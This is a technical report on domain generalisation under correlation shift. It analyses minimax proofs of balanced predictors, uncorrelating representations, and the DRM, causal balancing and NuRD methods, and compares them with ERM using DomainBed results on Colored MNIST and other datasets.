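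This conclusion covers fewer alternative predictors than the short proof does. Wang and colleagues compare the balanced predictor only with predictors that are optimal for some domain in the family, so their comparison may exclude a deliberate compromise between domains. Their family allows label frequencies to vary, but their proof does not cover domains where label and attribute are independent and some labels are more common than others. Requiring the same label frequencies in every domain, as the definition of correlation shift does, closes this small gap.

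The diversity assumption is stronger than it looks. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour agrees with the label 55% of the time, the best predictor gives colour so little weight that its loss would be only about 0.64 even if colour were wrong on every image, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A family that includes this domain therefore violates the assumption. The shape-only predictor is still minimax optimal if the family also includes a balanced domain, because the short proof does not use the assumption.

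Puli and colleagues had proved a similar result (Proposition 1) in the 2021 paper that introduced the Gaussian example from the previous section. They hold label frequencies fixed and require that every attribute value can occur with every label in every domain, which rules out diversity shift. They also make the same two assumptions about separability and diversity. Their example of sufficiently diverse domains is a Gaussian family with one input that measures the label and another that measures an attribute centred on a·y, where a can be any real number. By their formula, the best predictor for a = 1 is worse than guessing in domains where a is below about -0.07 or above about 4.07. Because a is unbounded, every predictor that relies on the attribute fails in some domain.

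Their proposition, unlike Wang and colleagues' theorem, scores predictors by *excess* loss, the amount by which a predictor's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss in that domain. The proof is valid for ordinary loss, but its last step fails for excess loss because the lowest possible loss varies between domains.

The difference matters in a version of Colored MNIST with four domains, where colour agrees with the label in 99%, 70%, 50% and 30% of cases. These domains meet all the proposition's assumptions. The table gives the largest loss and largest excess loss of two predictors, in nats.

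| Predictor | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only (best for the 50% domain) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Shape and colour (best for the 70% domain) | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The shape-only predictor has the smaller worst-case loss, as the proof implies. But its excess loss over the best achievable is large in the 99% domain, because it doesn't use colour, which is an almost perfect cue there. The proposition is therefore false as written, although the result holds for worst-case risk as this report defines it. Someone who cares more about excess loss in each domain would have reason to let the predictor make some use of colour.

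### When balancing is not enough

The assumption of separable features has more serious consequences, and Puli and colleagues' first Gaussian family shows what happens without it. With the second parameter of each distribution read as a variance, the family is

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(ay, 0.5), \quad x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y - z, 1.5), \quad x_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(y + z, 0.5).$$

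Domains differ only in a, and a = 0 gives the balanced domain. Raising y by one unit while holding z fixed raises both inputs by one unit, whatever the value of a. So the direct effect is stable across domains here, even by Pearl's definition.

The best predictor for balanced data is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{6x_1 + 10x_2}{23} = \frac{16y + 4z + \text{noise}}{23}.$$

It gives $x_2$ more weight because $x_2$ is less noisy. As a result, the two contributions of z do not cancel, and 4z remains in the numerator. In the balanced domain this is harmless, because z is just another source of noise there. When a is -4, however, z is centred on -4y, so the two terms cancel on average and the prediction contains no information about the label. In general, the predictor's mean squared error is

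$$\frac{(7 - 4a)^2 + 112}{529}.$$

Adding the two inputs cancels z, since $x_1 + x_2 = 2y + \text{noise}$. The best predictor that uses only this sum is $(x_1 + x_2)/3$, with an error of 1/3 in every domain. The table compares the errors of four predictors, calculated from the definition of the family.

| Predictor | a = -4 | a = -2 | a = -0.5 | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
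| Best for a = 1 | 3.10 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Best for a = 0 (balanced) | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Sum of the inputs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always predict 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing helps a great deal compared with training at a = 1, but it does not give the smallest worst-case risk. At a = -4 the balanced predictor is worse than one that ignores the inputs.

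Two details in the paper need correcting, though neither affects its conclusion. Puli and colleagues write that $x_1$ is positively correlated with the label at a = 0 and negatively at a = -2. This is true of $x_2$ instead, because the label's coefficient is 1 + a in $x_2$ and 1 - a in $x_1$. In their appendix, they also treat the noise in the two inputs as independent, although both inputs contain the random part of z. They conclude that the balanced predictor has a lower expected log-likelihood than ignoring the inputs when a is below -1 or above 5. With the shared noise included, the limits are about -2.1 and 5.6.

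The short proof fails here because the balanced predictor's risk varies across domains. But the proof doesn't require B to be balanced. It requires only a domain whose best predictor has equal risk in every domain, and this family has one at a = -0.5. There, $x_2$ is still the less noisy input, but it responds less to the label, by 0.5 per unit compared with 1.5 for $x_1$. These differences offset exactly, so the best predictor weights the inputs equally. The sum is therefore minimax optimal among predictors of every form, over any set of domains that includes a = -0.5.

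The set of domains matters as much here as it did with colours and digits. For every a between about -0.26 and 3.76, the balanced predictor has a lower error than the sum. Someone sure that a will stay in that range should prefer the balanced predictor, even though it does not eliminate the attribute.

### Uncorrelating representations

Puli and colleagues' remedy is to restrict which features the predictor may use. A *representation* r(x) is any summary of the input, such as a sum of coordinates or the output of a network's inner layer. They call it *uncorrelating* if, under the balanced distribution, the label and attribute remain independent once r(x) is known:

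$$y \perp z \mid r(x) \quad \text{under } P^B.$$

A representation r(x) passes the test if also knowing the attribute z would not improve a prediction of y made from r(x). The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ fails because someone who knew z could subtract its contribution and estimate y more accurately. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ contains no z, so it passes. Among the weighted sums $ux_1 + vx_2$, only those with u = v or u = -v pass. When u = -v, the sum reduces to z plus noise, which is safe to use but carries no information about the label under balance.

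An uncorrelating representation gives the same prediction rule whatever attribute value one conditions on:

$$P^B(y \mid r) = \frac{P(y)\,P(r \mid y, z)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,P(r \mid y', z)} \quad \text{for any possible } z.$$

(For a continuous label, an integral replaces the sum.) Every term on the right-hand side is the same in all domains. The formula from Wang and colleagues' proof then applies with r in place of x, so the predictor is never worse than guessing from label frequencies alone. Both theorems use the whole input, which is the special case where r(x) = x is already uncorrelating.

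Many representations can pass the test, so Puli and colleagues also prove a result about which one to choose. Suppose that, once one uncorrelating representation and the attribute are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the label. That representation is then at least as good as all the others in every domain, and so is any other uncorrelating representation that carries as much information about the label under balance. In their example of cows and penguins, the animal cut out from its background would qualify, as would the number of legs if the rest of the body gave no further information.

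This makes the goal practical, because a learner can look for the most informative uncorrelating representation using balanced data alone. But the guarantee holds only among uncorrelating representations, so a predictor outside that class can still do better in some domains, as the balanced predictor does at a = 1.

An uncorrelating representation may still contain the attribute. In another of their examples, the label is binary, and a signal agrees with it 90% of the time when z is negative but only 50% of the time when z is positive, like a camera that works by day and records only static at night. The input consists of the signal and the sign of z. Under balance, the sign of z alone gives no information about the label, but it shows how reliable the signal is. The balanced predictor is therefore 90% confident when z is negative and 50% confident when z is positive, and the whole input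 qualifies as an uncorrelating representation even though it includes the sign of z.

Other methods impose the stricter condition that the representation and the label be jointly independent of the attribute. Puli and colleagues prove that in this example, every representation meeting that condition is worse than the full input in at least one domain. Learning only the direct effect therefore differs from deleting the attribute, because the predictor may use the attribute to interpret other evidence but should not treat it as evidence for a label.

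### Is the background an effect of the animal?

The graph has an arrow from label to background, but a cow does not cause the grass around it. The two appear together because farmers put cows on grass, or because photographers choose scenes with both. If the arrow is wrong, Pearl's formulas lose their intended meaning. $Z_{y'}$ is supposed to be the background this picture would have had with a different animal, but replacing a cow in a field with a camel would leave the field unchanged.

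Li and colleagues raise this point themselves and reply that a model without human knowledge can reasonably interpret the correlation as an indirect effect. They add that Z can then include every common cause of the label and the image, which leaves no hidden confounding between the two. Wang and colleagues avoid the question by drawing the link between label and attribute as a dashed line to represent a correlation that varies between domains.

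Colored MNIST, the standard test case, fits the causal story even less well. Its label comes from the digit, and its colour comes from the label, so changing the label just before the colouring step would change the colour but not the handwriting. Taken literally, the label's effect on the image is therefore entirely indirect. Its direct effect, in Pearl's sense, is zero, so a model that learned only the direct effect would learn nothing useful.

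This objection does not affect the minimax proof, because the proof does not use the direction of the arrows. It requires the distribution of shape given the label to be the same in every domain and unaffected by colour. That is true of Colored MNIST, even though the shape came before the label. "Direct effect" is therefore a name for the part of the relation between Y and X that remains when the attribute is held fixed, which is what the theorems are about.

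Direction does matter for judging whether $P(x \mid y, z)$ will stay fixed in practice. Suppose cows and grass are linked because of how an editor selects photographs. If the editor selects only by animal and background, the remaining cows on grass look like any other cows on grass, and the argument holds. But if editors also discard pictures in which the animal is hard to see, and their standards differ between countries, then the appearance of a cow on grass varies between domains too, and making animal and background independent would not remove that variation.

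Putting every common cause into Z has a similar drawback. If a country's climate affects both which animals live there and how thick their coats are, coat thickness becomes part of Z. The attribute then includes part of the animal's appearance, which makes it harder to find features that reflect the label alone.

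## How the indirect effect is removed in practice, and with what results

The proofs assume a balanced distribution, but real training data is unbalanced and often doesn't record the attribute. A practical method must therefore find the attribute and then stop it from predicting the label. Direct-effect risk minimisation (DRM), proposed by Li and colleagues, finds the attribute from differences between the training domains.

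### Stage one: finding the attribute

DRM first trains two networks together. The *extractor* G turns an image x into a vector $\hat{z}$. The *discriminator* D takes that vector and the label y, and outputs a probability for each training domain. Training minimises the cross-entropy for the true domain e:

$$\min_{G,\,D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y,e}\big[-\log D_e(G(x),\,y)\big].$$

The causal graph explains why $\hat{z}$ should capture the attribute. The domain has an arrow only to the attribute, so once the label and the attribute are known, nothing else in the image helps to identify the domain. Suppose 90% of cows are on grass in one country and 80% in another, with equally many photographs from each. A cow on grass then comes from the first country with probability 0.9/1.7, or 53%, and a cow on sand with probability 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The shape of the cow's legs doesn't change these probabilities,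 because cows look the same in both countries, so the extractor can lower the loss only by passing on the background.

The discriminator also needs the label. If camels are on sand as often as cows are on grass, half of each country's pictures show grass, so the background is informative about the country only in combination with the animal. Because the discriminator already has the label, the loss neither rewards nor penalises the extractor for encoding the animal.

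The signal can be weak. In this example, the best possible discriminator identifies the right country for 55% of photographs, compared with 50% for random guessing, and its cross-entropy is only about 0.01 nats lower than that of guessing. The same figures hold for the "+90%" and "+80%" domains of Colored MNIST.

Some earlier methods also use a domain discriminator, but they train the feature extractor to make it fail, so the two networks have opposing objectives. DRM's networks share one objective, which Li and colleagues consider easier to optimise and more stable.

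### Stage two: pairing examples

The second stage trains the classifier. For each example in a batch, DRM finds the training example with the closest $\hat{z}$ among those with a different label, and adds it to the batch. If the classes differ in size, DRM adds each of these matches only with a certain probability, to keep the label frequencies unchanged. It then updates the classifier with an ordinary ERM step on the enlarged batch, though other training methods could be used instead.

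If stage one has worked, the extractor turns a photograph of a cow on grass from the first country into a vector that represents green ground and little else. DRM compares this vector with those of the same country's camel photographs. About 10% of these show a camel on grass, so the nearest neighbour should be one of them. The two photographs then enter the batch together, and because both show grass, the background doesn't help distinguish the cow from the camel.

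With perfect matching, a batch of 100 photographs from this country changes as follows.

| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original batch | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Partners added | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Enlarged batch | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The 45 partners added are existing photographs of camels on grass, drawn from the same small stock as the original five, so the classifier trains on each one about nine times as often as on each camel on sand. If the country had no camels on grass, the search would still return a camel on a different background, and the batch would stay unbalanced.

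DRM pairs the validation examples in the same way. Training normally produces many candidate models, from different settings and different stages of training, and the validation set is used to choose one. In the first two domains of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape with 75%, so ordinary validation favours models that rely on colour. On a perfectly paired validation set, colour's accuracy falls to 50% and shape's stays at 75%. All the validation images come from the training domains, so model selection uses no data from the test domain.

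### Causal balancing and nuisance-randomised distillation

The two papers whose minimax theorems appear in the previous section also propose algorithms. In causal balancing, Wang and colleagues find the attribute with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The decoder also receives the label, so the numbers need to describe only what the label leaves out. The distribution of these numbers given the label can differ between domains, but all domains share one decoder.

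The fitted model gives each example a *propensity score*, the list of probabilities of each label given the attribute:

$$s^e(z) = \big(p^e(y=1 \mid z),\, \ldots,\, p^e(y=m \mid z)\big).$$

The method then matches examples from the same domain that have different labels but similar scores. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced this kind of matching in 1983 to estimate treatment effects by comparing people who had been equally likely to receive the treatment. The matched backgrounds don't have to look alike. If a hedge and a pasture each make a cow 90% probable, the method can match a cow beside a hedge with a camel on a pasture.

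With m classes, full balance requires m − 1 partners for every example. Suppose there are ten classes and a certain colour accompanies one of them 90% of the time. By Wang and colleagues' formula, one perfectly matched partner per example cuts that share to 46%, and nine partners cut it to 10%. But using more partners produces more poor matches. In their ten-class experiment, accuracy levelled off well before the maximum number of partners and then declined slightly.

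Wang and colleagues prove that a model that fits the training data perfectly recovers the attribute's statistics, up to an invertible linear transformation, if the data is varied enough. If the attribute has n components, each with a distribution described by k parameters, the data needs more than nk combinations of label and domain, and these must differ enough from each other. Two labels and two training domains make four combinations, which is enough for one normally distributed component with its own mean and variance. Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, has 65 classes and three training domains, which is enough for 97 such components. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for data with many classes or domains.

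Nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), from the 2021 paper by Puli and colleagues, starts with more information. Someone must name the attribute and measure it in the training data. A single training domain is then enough, and the finished classifier does not need the measurement. The first step gives each example the weight p(y)/p(y|z), which makes label and attribute independent:

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}\,p(x, y, z) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x \mid y, z).$$

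In the first country, a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a camel on grass gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The camel's weight is nine times the cow's, as with DRM's pairing, so in the ideal case both methods train on the same distribution. A separate model estimates p(y|z) for each example without training on that example, since memorised labels would distort the weights. Another version of NuRD trains a generative model and samples balanced images from it.

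The second step, distillation, deals with features that mix label and attribute, for which balancing alone is not enough. It looks for a representation r(x) and a classifier that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid r(x))\big] - \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big)$$

on the balanced data. The mutual information I is zero when the attribute is independent of the label and representation taken together, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the stricter condition mentioned in the previous section, which can exclude useful representations. Puli and colleagues use it because training under the weaker condition can get stuck on representations that contain only the attribute and noise. DRM and causal balancing have no equivalent step.

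| Method | What it needs for training | What its authors prove |
|---|---|---|
| DRM | Domain labels, and domains in which the correlation differs | Nothing formal about recovering the attribute |
| Causal balancing | Domain labels, and enough combinations of label and domain | Recovery of the attribute's statistics up to a linear transformation |
| NuRD | A measurement of the attribute, from one domain or more | The ideal solution is the best in every domain among representations that meet the stricter condition |

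All three also need counterexamples, such as camels on grass, unless a generative model can supply them.

NuRD can use a crude measurement of the attribute. For bird pictures, Puli and colleagues used the pixels around the edge to represent the background. They trained on pictures in which 90% of birds had the matching background and tested on pictures with the proportions reversed. Reweighting with distillation scored 83%, compared with 66% for ERM and 90% for a model trained on data with no correlation. They then combined two collections of chest X-rays so that 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the other. Using the border outside the lungs as the attribute, NuRD scored 61% on the reversed test set, compared with 37% for ERM and 50% for guessing. The border evidently captures some of the difference between the collections,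 but a scanner can affect the whole image. On a version of Colored MNIST with only the digits 0 and 1, where colour describes the attribute completely, NuRD reached the 75% ceiling.

### DRM's results on five data sets

Li and colleagues tested DRM under the protocol of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed benchmark, which holds out each domain in turn, trains on the others and searches over random hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They selected models by training-domain validation and compared DRM with ERM and 13 specialised methods.

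All five data sets have the "+90%", "+80%" and "-90%" domains of Colored MNIST, which is the first of them. The other four are:

- **3DShapes.** These are computer-generated scenes, with a correlation between the colour of the floor and the orientation of the scene. The paper's appendix gives orientation, divided into two categories, as the label, while its main text lists floor colour as the stable feature.
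- **DSprites.** The label is the horizontal position of a simple shape, and the attribute is its vertical position. Li and colleagues chose two similar properties to make them harder to separate.
- **CelebA-HB.** The label is whether a face has no beard, and the attribute is whether the person is wearing a hat.
- **CelebA-NS.** The label is whether the person is smiling, and the attribute is whether they are wearing a necktie.

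The two CelebA sets use real photographs, but the researchers created the correlations by choosing which photographs to include. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The best baseline can be a different method in each column.

| Data set | Worst domain: ERM | Worst domain: best baseline | Worst domain: DRM | Average: ERM | Average: best baseline | Average: DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.0 | 10.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 71.2 |
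| 3DShapes | 10.1 | 10.8 | 74.5 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 74.8 |
| DSprites | 13.8 | 15.0 | 73.3 | 54.0 | 59.7 | 73.8 |
| CelebA-HB | 16.8 | 23.5 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 66.1 |
| CelebA-NS | 21.1 | 27.6 | 59.9 | 52.7 | 54.9 | 65.4 |

Every baseline scored below 30% in the worst domain of every data set, so differences in tuning are unlikely to explain gaps this large. On the three synthetic sets, DRM comes close to 75%, the limit that label noise imposes on any rule that ignores the attribute. It does less well on the face data set, CelebA-HB, where its worst-domain accuracy has an uncertainty of nearly five points and is about eight points lower than its accuracy in the other two domains. This suggests that the hat still has some influence.

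Other evidence from the face data supports the idea that stage one finds the attribute. When Li and colleagues plotted the extracted vectors in two dimensions, faces with hats tended to cluster together, as did faces without hats. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifiers highlighted the hat for ERM and the beard area for DRM. The maps cover only a few images, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracies.

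The next table breaks down the Colored MNIST results by held-out domain, since the averages don't show how the failure is distributed. It also lists how often colour agrees with the label when the two training domains are pooled equally. ARM (adaptive risk minimisation) is a meta-learning method that had the highest average of the baselines.

| Held-out domain | Colour agreement in training | ERM | ARM | DRM |
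|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 45% | 71.7 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| +80% | 50% | 72.9 | 76.5 | 72.4 |
| -90% | 85% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 69.7 |

Only the last row is a hard test. In the first two rows, the reversed domain is part of the training data and nearly cancels the correlation, so ERM already learns shape from almost balanced data and DRM has no advantage. ERM's average of 51.5% comes from two good classifiers and one that is wrong nine times out of ten, not from guessing. ARM's higher average comes entirely from the two easy rows, where its accuracy is above the 75% that shape alone allows, so it must be using colour.

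Independent experiments have reproduced ERM's collapse. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reran DomainBed with training-domain validation. In the "-90%" domain, ERM got 10.1% accuracy, CORAL (which matches feature distributions across domains) got 10.2%, and the paper's own new method got 10.0%. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) examined model selection on the same three splits. Validation accuracy predicted test accuracy closely when either of the first two domains was held out, but poorly when the "-90%" domain was. Neither comparison includes DRM, so they don't replicate its 69.7% accuracy.

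Causal balancing improved accuracy less on the same test. Wang and colleagues reached 37.6% in the "-90%" domain with ERM as the training method and 57.2% with CORAL. Choosing models on the test domain itself raised the ERM figure only to 38.4%, so ordinary validation is not the main reason it was low. Causal balancing with ERM did much better with more classes, scoring 69.8% on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, against 14.3% for ERM alone. One would expect this from Wang and colleagues' recovery theorem, because ten labels and two domains give 20 combinations instead of four.

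### How much comes from validation

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of balanced validation alone. The table shows accuracy in the "-90%" domain of Colored MNIST for three training methods. One of these, IRM, comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* and looks for a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. The third column of figures, from Wang and colleagues, gives accuracy when the test domain itself is used to choose the model.

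| Training method | Ordinary validation | Balanced validation | Validation on the test domain | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 68.0 |

For ERM and CORAL, selecting models with balanced validation worked about as well as selecting them with validation on the test domain. The search had evidently already produced better models than those selected with ordinary validation. But ERM's accuracy of 30.7% is still worse than guessing, so better model selection alone does not solve the problem. Most of DRM's gain for ERM comes after the training batches are balanced as well.

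Model selection matters much more for IRM. It scores 58.5% with validation on the test domain but 10.2% with ordinary validation, so a published figure for IRM means little unless the selection rule is also given. Once both training and validation are balanced, IRM and CORAL do no better than ERM on Colored MNIST. On CelebA-HB, IRM scores 65.7% against ERM's 61.0%, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the ERM figure.

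The study does not report results for balanced training with ordinary validation, so it is unclear how often ordinary validation would select a poor model from those trained on balanced batches.

### Little effect under diversity shift

DRM makes almost no difference on data where diversity shift dominates. It scores 84.8% on PACS, against 85.5% for ERM, and 65.7% on Office-Home, against 66.5%. On Terra Incognita it scores 48.2%, against 46.1% for ERM, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty in ERM's result.

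DRM averages 69.5% across the seven DomainBed data sets and ERM averages 66.6%, but Colored MNIST accounts for 2.8 points of the 2.9-point difference. Over the other six data sets, DRM averages 69.2% and ERM 69.1%. Colored MNIST also accounts for nearly all of the 2.2-point average gain from causal balancing with CORAL.

We would expect this from how pairing works. In PACS, the extractor can identify the domain from a picture's style, and pairing then matches, for example, a sketch of a dog with a sketch of a horse. If every kind of animal appears in every style, style hardly predicts the label, so balancing has little to remove. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on rotated digits. All digits in a domain are rotated by the same angle, so angle and label are already independent within it, and matching may only add noise.

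### What the experiments leave untested

All five successes come from problems with two classes and one attribute that the researchers deliberately linked to the label, and each training domain includes a fair number of counterexamples. Li and colleagues argue that selection bias creates correlations like these in real data, and that researchers overlook this bias because they usually shuffle their data sets. This is a reasonable reason to study the problem, but it does not show how often a correlation of +80% or +90% becomes -90% outside an experiment. A later section takes up that question.

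More classes would make the correlation harder for DRM to remove, because it adds at most one partner per example however many classes there are, and the ten-class calculation above suggests that a single partner can leave much of the correlation in place. If several attributes varied with the label, such as background, season and camera, a good partner would have to match on all of them, and the data might contain few or no such examples. Neither situation arises in the five data sets.

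### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods reach high accuracy on Colored MNIST or similar data, but most use information that DRM does not use. The method in *Moment Alignment* uses only labelled training domains and ordinary validation, and it fails in the reversed domain as completely as ERM.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an average of 68.5% over the three domains for model-based domain generalisation, a little below DRM's 71.2%. This method constrains the classifier to behave similarly when a model of the variation between domains alters an image, for example by turning a 5 green. To choose hyperparameters, it holds out whole training domains in turn. The training records show that the constraint was satisfied early when "+90%" or "+80%" was held out, but with "-90%" held out, the algorithm had to keep increasing the penalty to enforce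 it.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also tests on Colored MNIST but validates on data from the test domain. That choice alone raises IRM's score by 48 points, so the paper's scores are not comparable with DRM's.

A user can also mark the unstable relationship in a causal diagram. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) takes a diagram in which the mechanism that assigns colour is marked as liable to change, then trains against the worst domain consistent with the diagram and the data. Across such domains, the worst-case risk on Colored MNIST was about 0.95 for ERM and 0.65 for IRM, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The diagram serves the same purpose as DRM's first stage, and the result depends on the user having marked the right mechanism.

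Training with unlabelled images from the test domain works on some datasets and fails on others. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained on three of the four combinations of label and attribute and tested on the fourth. Their method also used unlabelled images of the fourth combination and a small labelled validation set. It reached 87.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, where ERM reached 48.4% and 35.5%, but only 7.5% on Colored MNIST. The method gives the unlabelled images provisional labels by mixing the predictions of classifiers trained on the original data. If all of those classifiers predict from colour, every mixture of them will too, which probably explains the failure. A method trained with labelled images from the fourth combination reached 73.1% on Colored MNIST.

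Generative models can now produce counterexamples. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the main object in each picture and generated four new backgrounds for it. They trained a network to represent these versions alike, then fine-tuned it with GroupDRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, only slightly above the 91.6% of GroupDRO without the generated images. On MetaShift, another dataset with misleading contexts, it rose from 67.1% to 81.7%. The method requires group labels and knowledge that the background is what should vary.

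*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) comes closest to the ceiling among these newer methods. It uses pairs of images that differ only in the attribute, such as the same digit in red and in green. Before each ordinary training step, the method adjusts the network so that its features contribute to the answer in the same way for both images. If the predictions still differ too often within pairs, the method makes the ordinary step smaller. Accuracy in the reversed domain of Colored MNIST was 72.8%, almost the same as the 73.1% of a network trained on greyscale digits. This result required 1,208 pairs, about 3% of the training set, but 40 pairs were enough for 67.6%. The researchers tuned their settings on part of the test set, so this result, too, uses information that DRM did not use.

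Pairs can also help when the training data contain no counterexamples for matching or reweighting to use. In one version of Waterbirds, every training picture shows the expected background. With 124 artificial pairs, Surner and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%. They had less success with hair colour in CelebA, where the attribute is gender and an image editor produced the pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, up from 47.8% for ERM but well below GroupDRO's 88.9%. Editing a face to change its apparent gender often also changes the hair, so the pairs did not isolate the attribute.

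## The case for ordinary training on every feature

The minimax argument matters only if the attribute may mislead in some future domain. Defenders of ordinary training doubt that this happens often. They argue that a feature that predicts well in several hospitals or states usually keeps some of its value in the next one, so discarding it lowers accuracy now to protect against something that may never occur. They also point out that methods that discard features have rarely beaten ERM when both were tuned equally carefully.

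Requiring features to be stable also does more harm as the number of domains grows. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each added domain shrinks the set of features that are invariant across all domains. A method that requires complete invariance may therefore discard a feature that works in nine hospitals because it fails in the tenth.

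### DomainBed

The main evidence for ERM's record comes from DomainBed, a benchmark Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020. Earlier papers had used different networks, data sets and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method. DomainBed's first release ran ERM and eight specialised methods under the same conditions on seven image data sets. Two are synthetic, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, and the others are PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita, VLCS (photographs from four older collections) and DomainNet (pictures in six styles, from clip art to photographs).

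Five of the eight competing methods aim to make some property of the learned features the same in every domain: IRM, CORAL, and three methods similar to CORAL (MMD, DANN and C-DANN). Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains, and MLDG simulates the shift by splitting the training domains into practice and test sets.

For each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They then compared three rules for choosing among the trained models:

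1. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains without each training domain in turn, then picks the settings that did best on the omitted domains. It assumes that all domains, including the new one, come from a common distribution over domains.
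3. Test-domain validation picks the model using labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, and they limited each method to 20 looks at the data.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the seven data sets. A later release has slightly different figures, some of which appear in the previous section.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
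|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beats ERM by more than 0.9 points in any column. ERM's average varies by 5.1 points with the selection rule, so the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of method.

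ERM also beat the best published results on four data sets, by margins from 0.8 points on Rotated MNIST to 2.0 on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training images. They acknowledge that some rival methods might overtake ERM with the same advantages.

This is good evidence that nobody had found a general replacement for ERM, but much weaker evidence about correlation shift, which is the main problem in only one of the seven data sets, Colored MNIST. With training-domain validation, every method averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST, so ERM did as badly as the rest. With test-domain validation, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. But IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM on average over the other six data sets, so its advantage was specific to the kind of shift it was designed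 for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that no test on the training domains can confirm that the invariance a method assumes will hold.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

ERM remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives for recognising activities from phone sensors in two evaluation settings. No alternative was significantly better than ERM overall in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one of them. The strongest alternative, a refined version of ERM called ERM++, scored 0.8 points higher than ERM, but the difference was not statistically significant. ERM++ improved results for two of the network designs by 2.0 and 2.3 points, so practitioners using either design might still want it.

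Reruns also tend to shrink published gains. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published score of 56.4% on Terra Incognita for IB-ERM, a method that compresses the network's features, and a benchmark figure of 46.1% for ERM. In the paper's reruns, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%. The lead fell from about ten points to about one, partly because ERM's score rose. On Office-Home, ERM scored higher than IB-ERM in the rerun, 67.1% to 65.6%.

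Tables that mix results from different papers can also err in ERM's favour. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists ERM at 44.0% on DomainNet, above 17 specialised methods, including CORAL at 41.5%. In DomainBed's first release, ERM scored 41.2% and CORAL 41.8% on the same data. Much of ERM's lead in the 2025 table is therefore probably due to better training, which might have helped CORAL too.

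### Do varied training domains explain ERM's success?

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that these results arise because ERM learns a predictor close to the invariant one when the training domains differ enough from each other. If so, sufficiently varied training data would make a special method unnecessary.

Their motivating example is a regression. A stable feature $z_1$ determines the label up to noise, $y = \gamma z_1 + \varepsilon_1$, and the attribute is a noisy copy of the label, $z_2 = y + \varepsilon_2$. If the two noise terms are independent with variances b and c, ERM predicts

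$$\hat{y} = \frac{c}{b+c}\,\gamma z_1 + \frac{b}{b+c}\,z_2.$$

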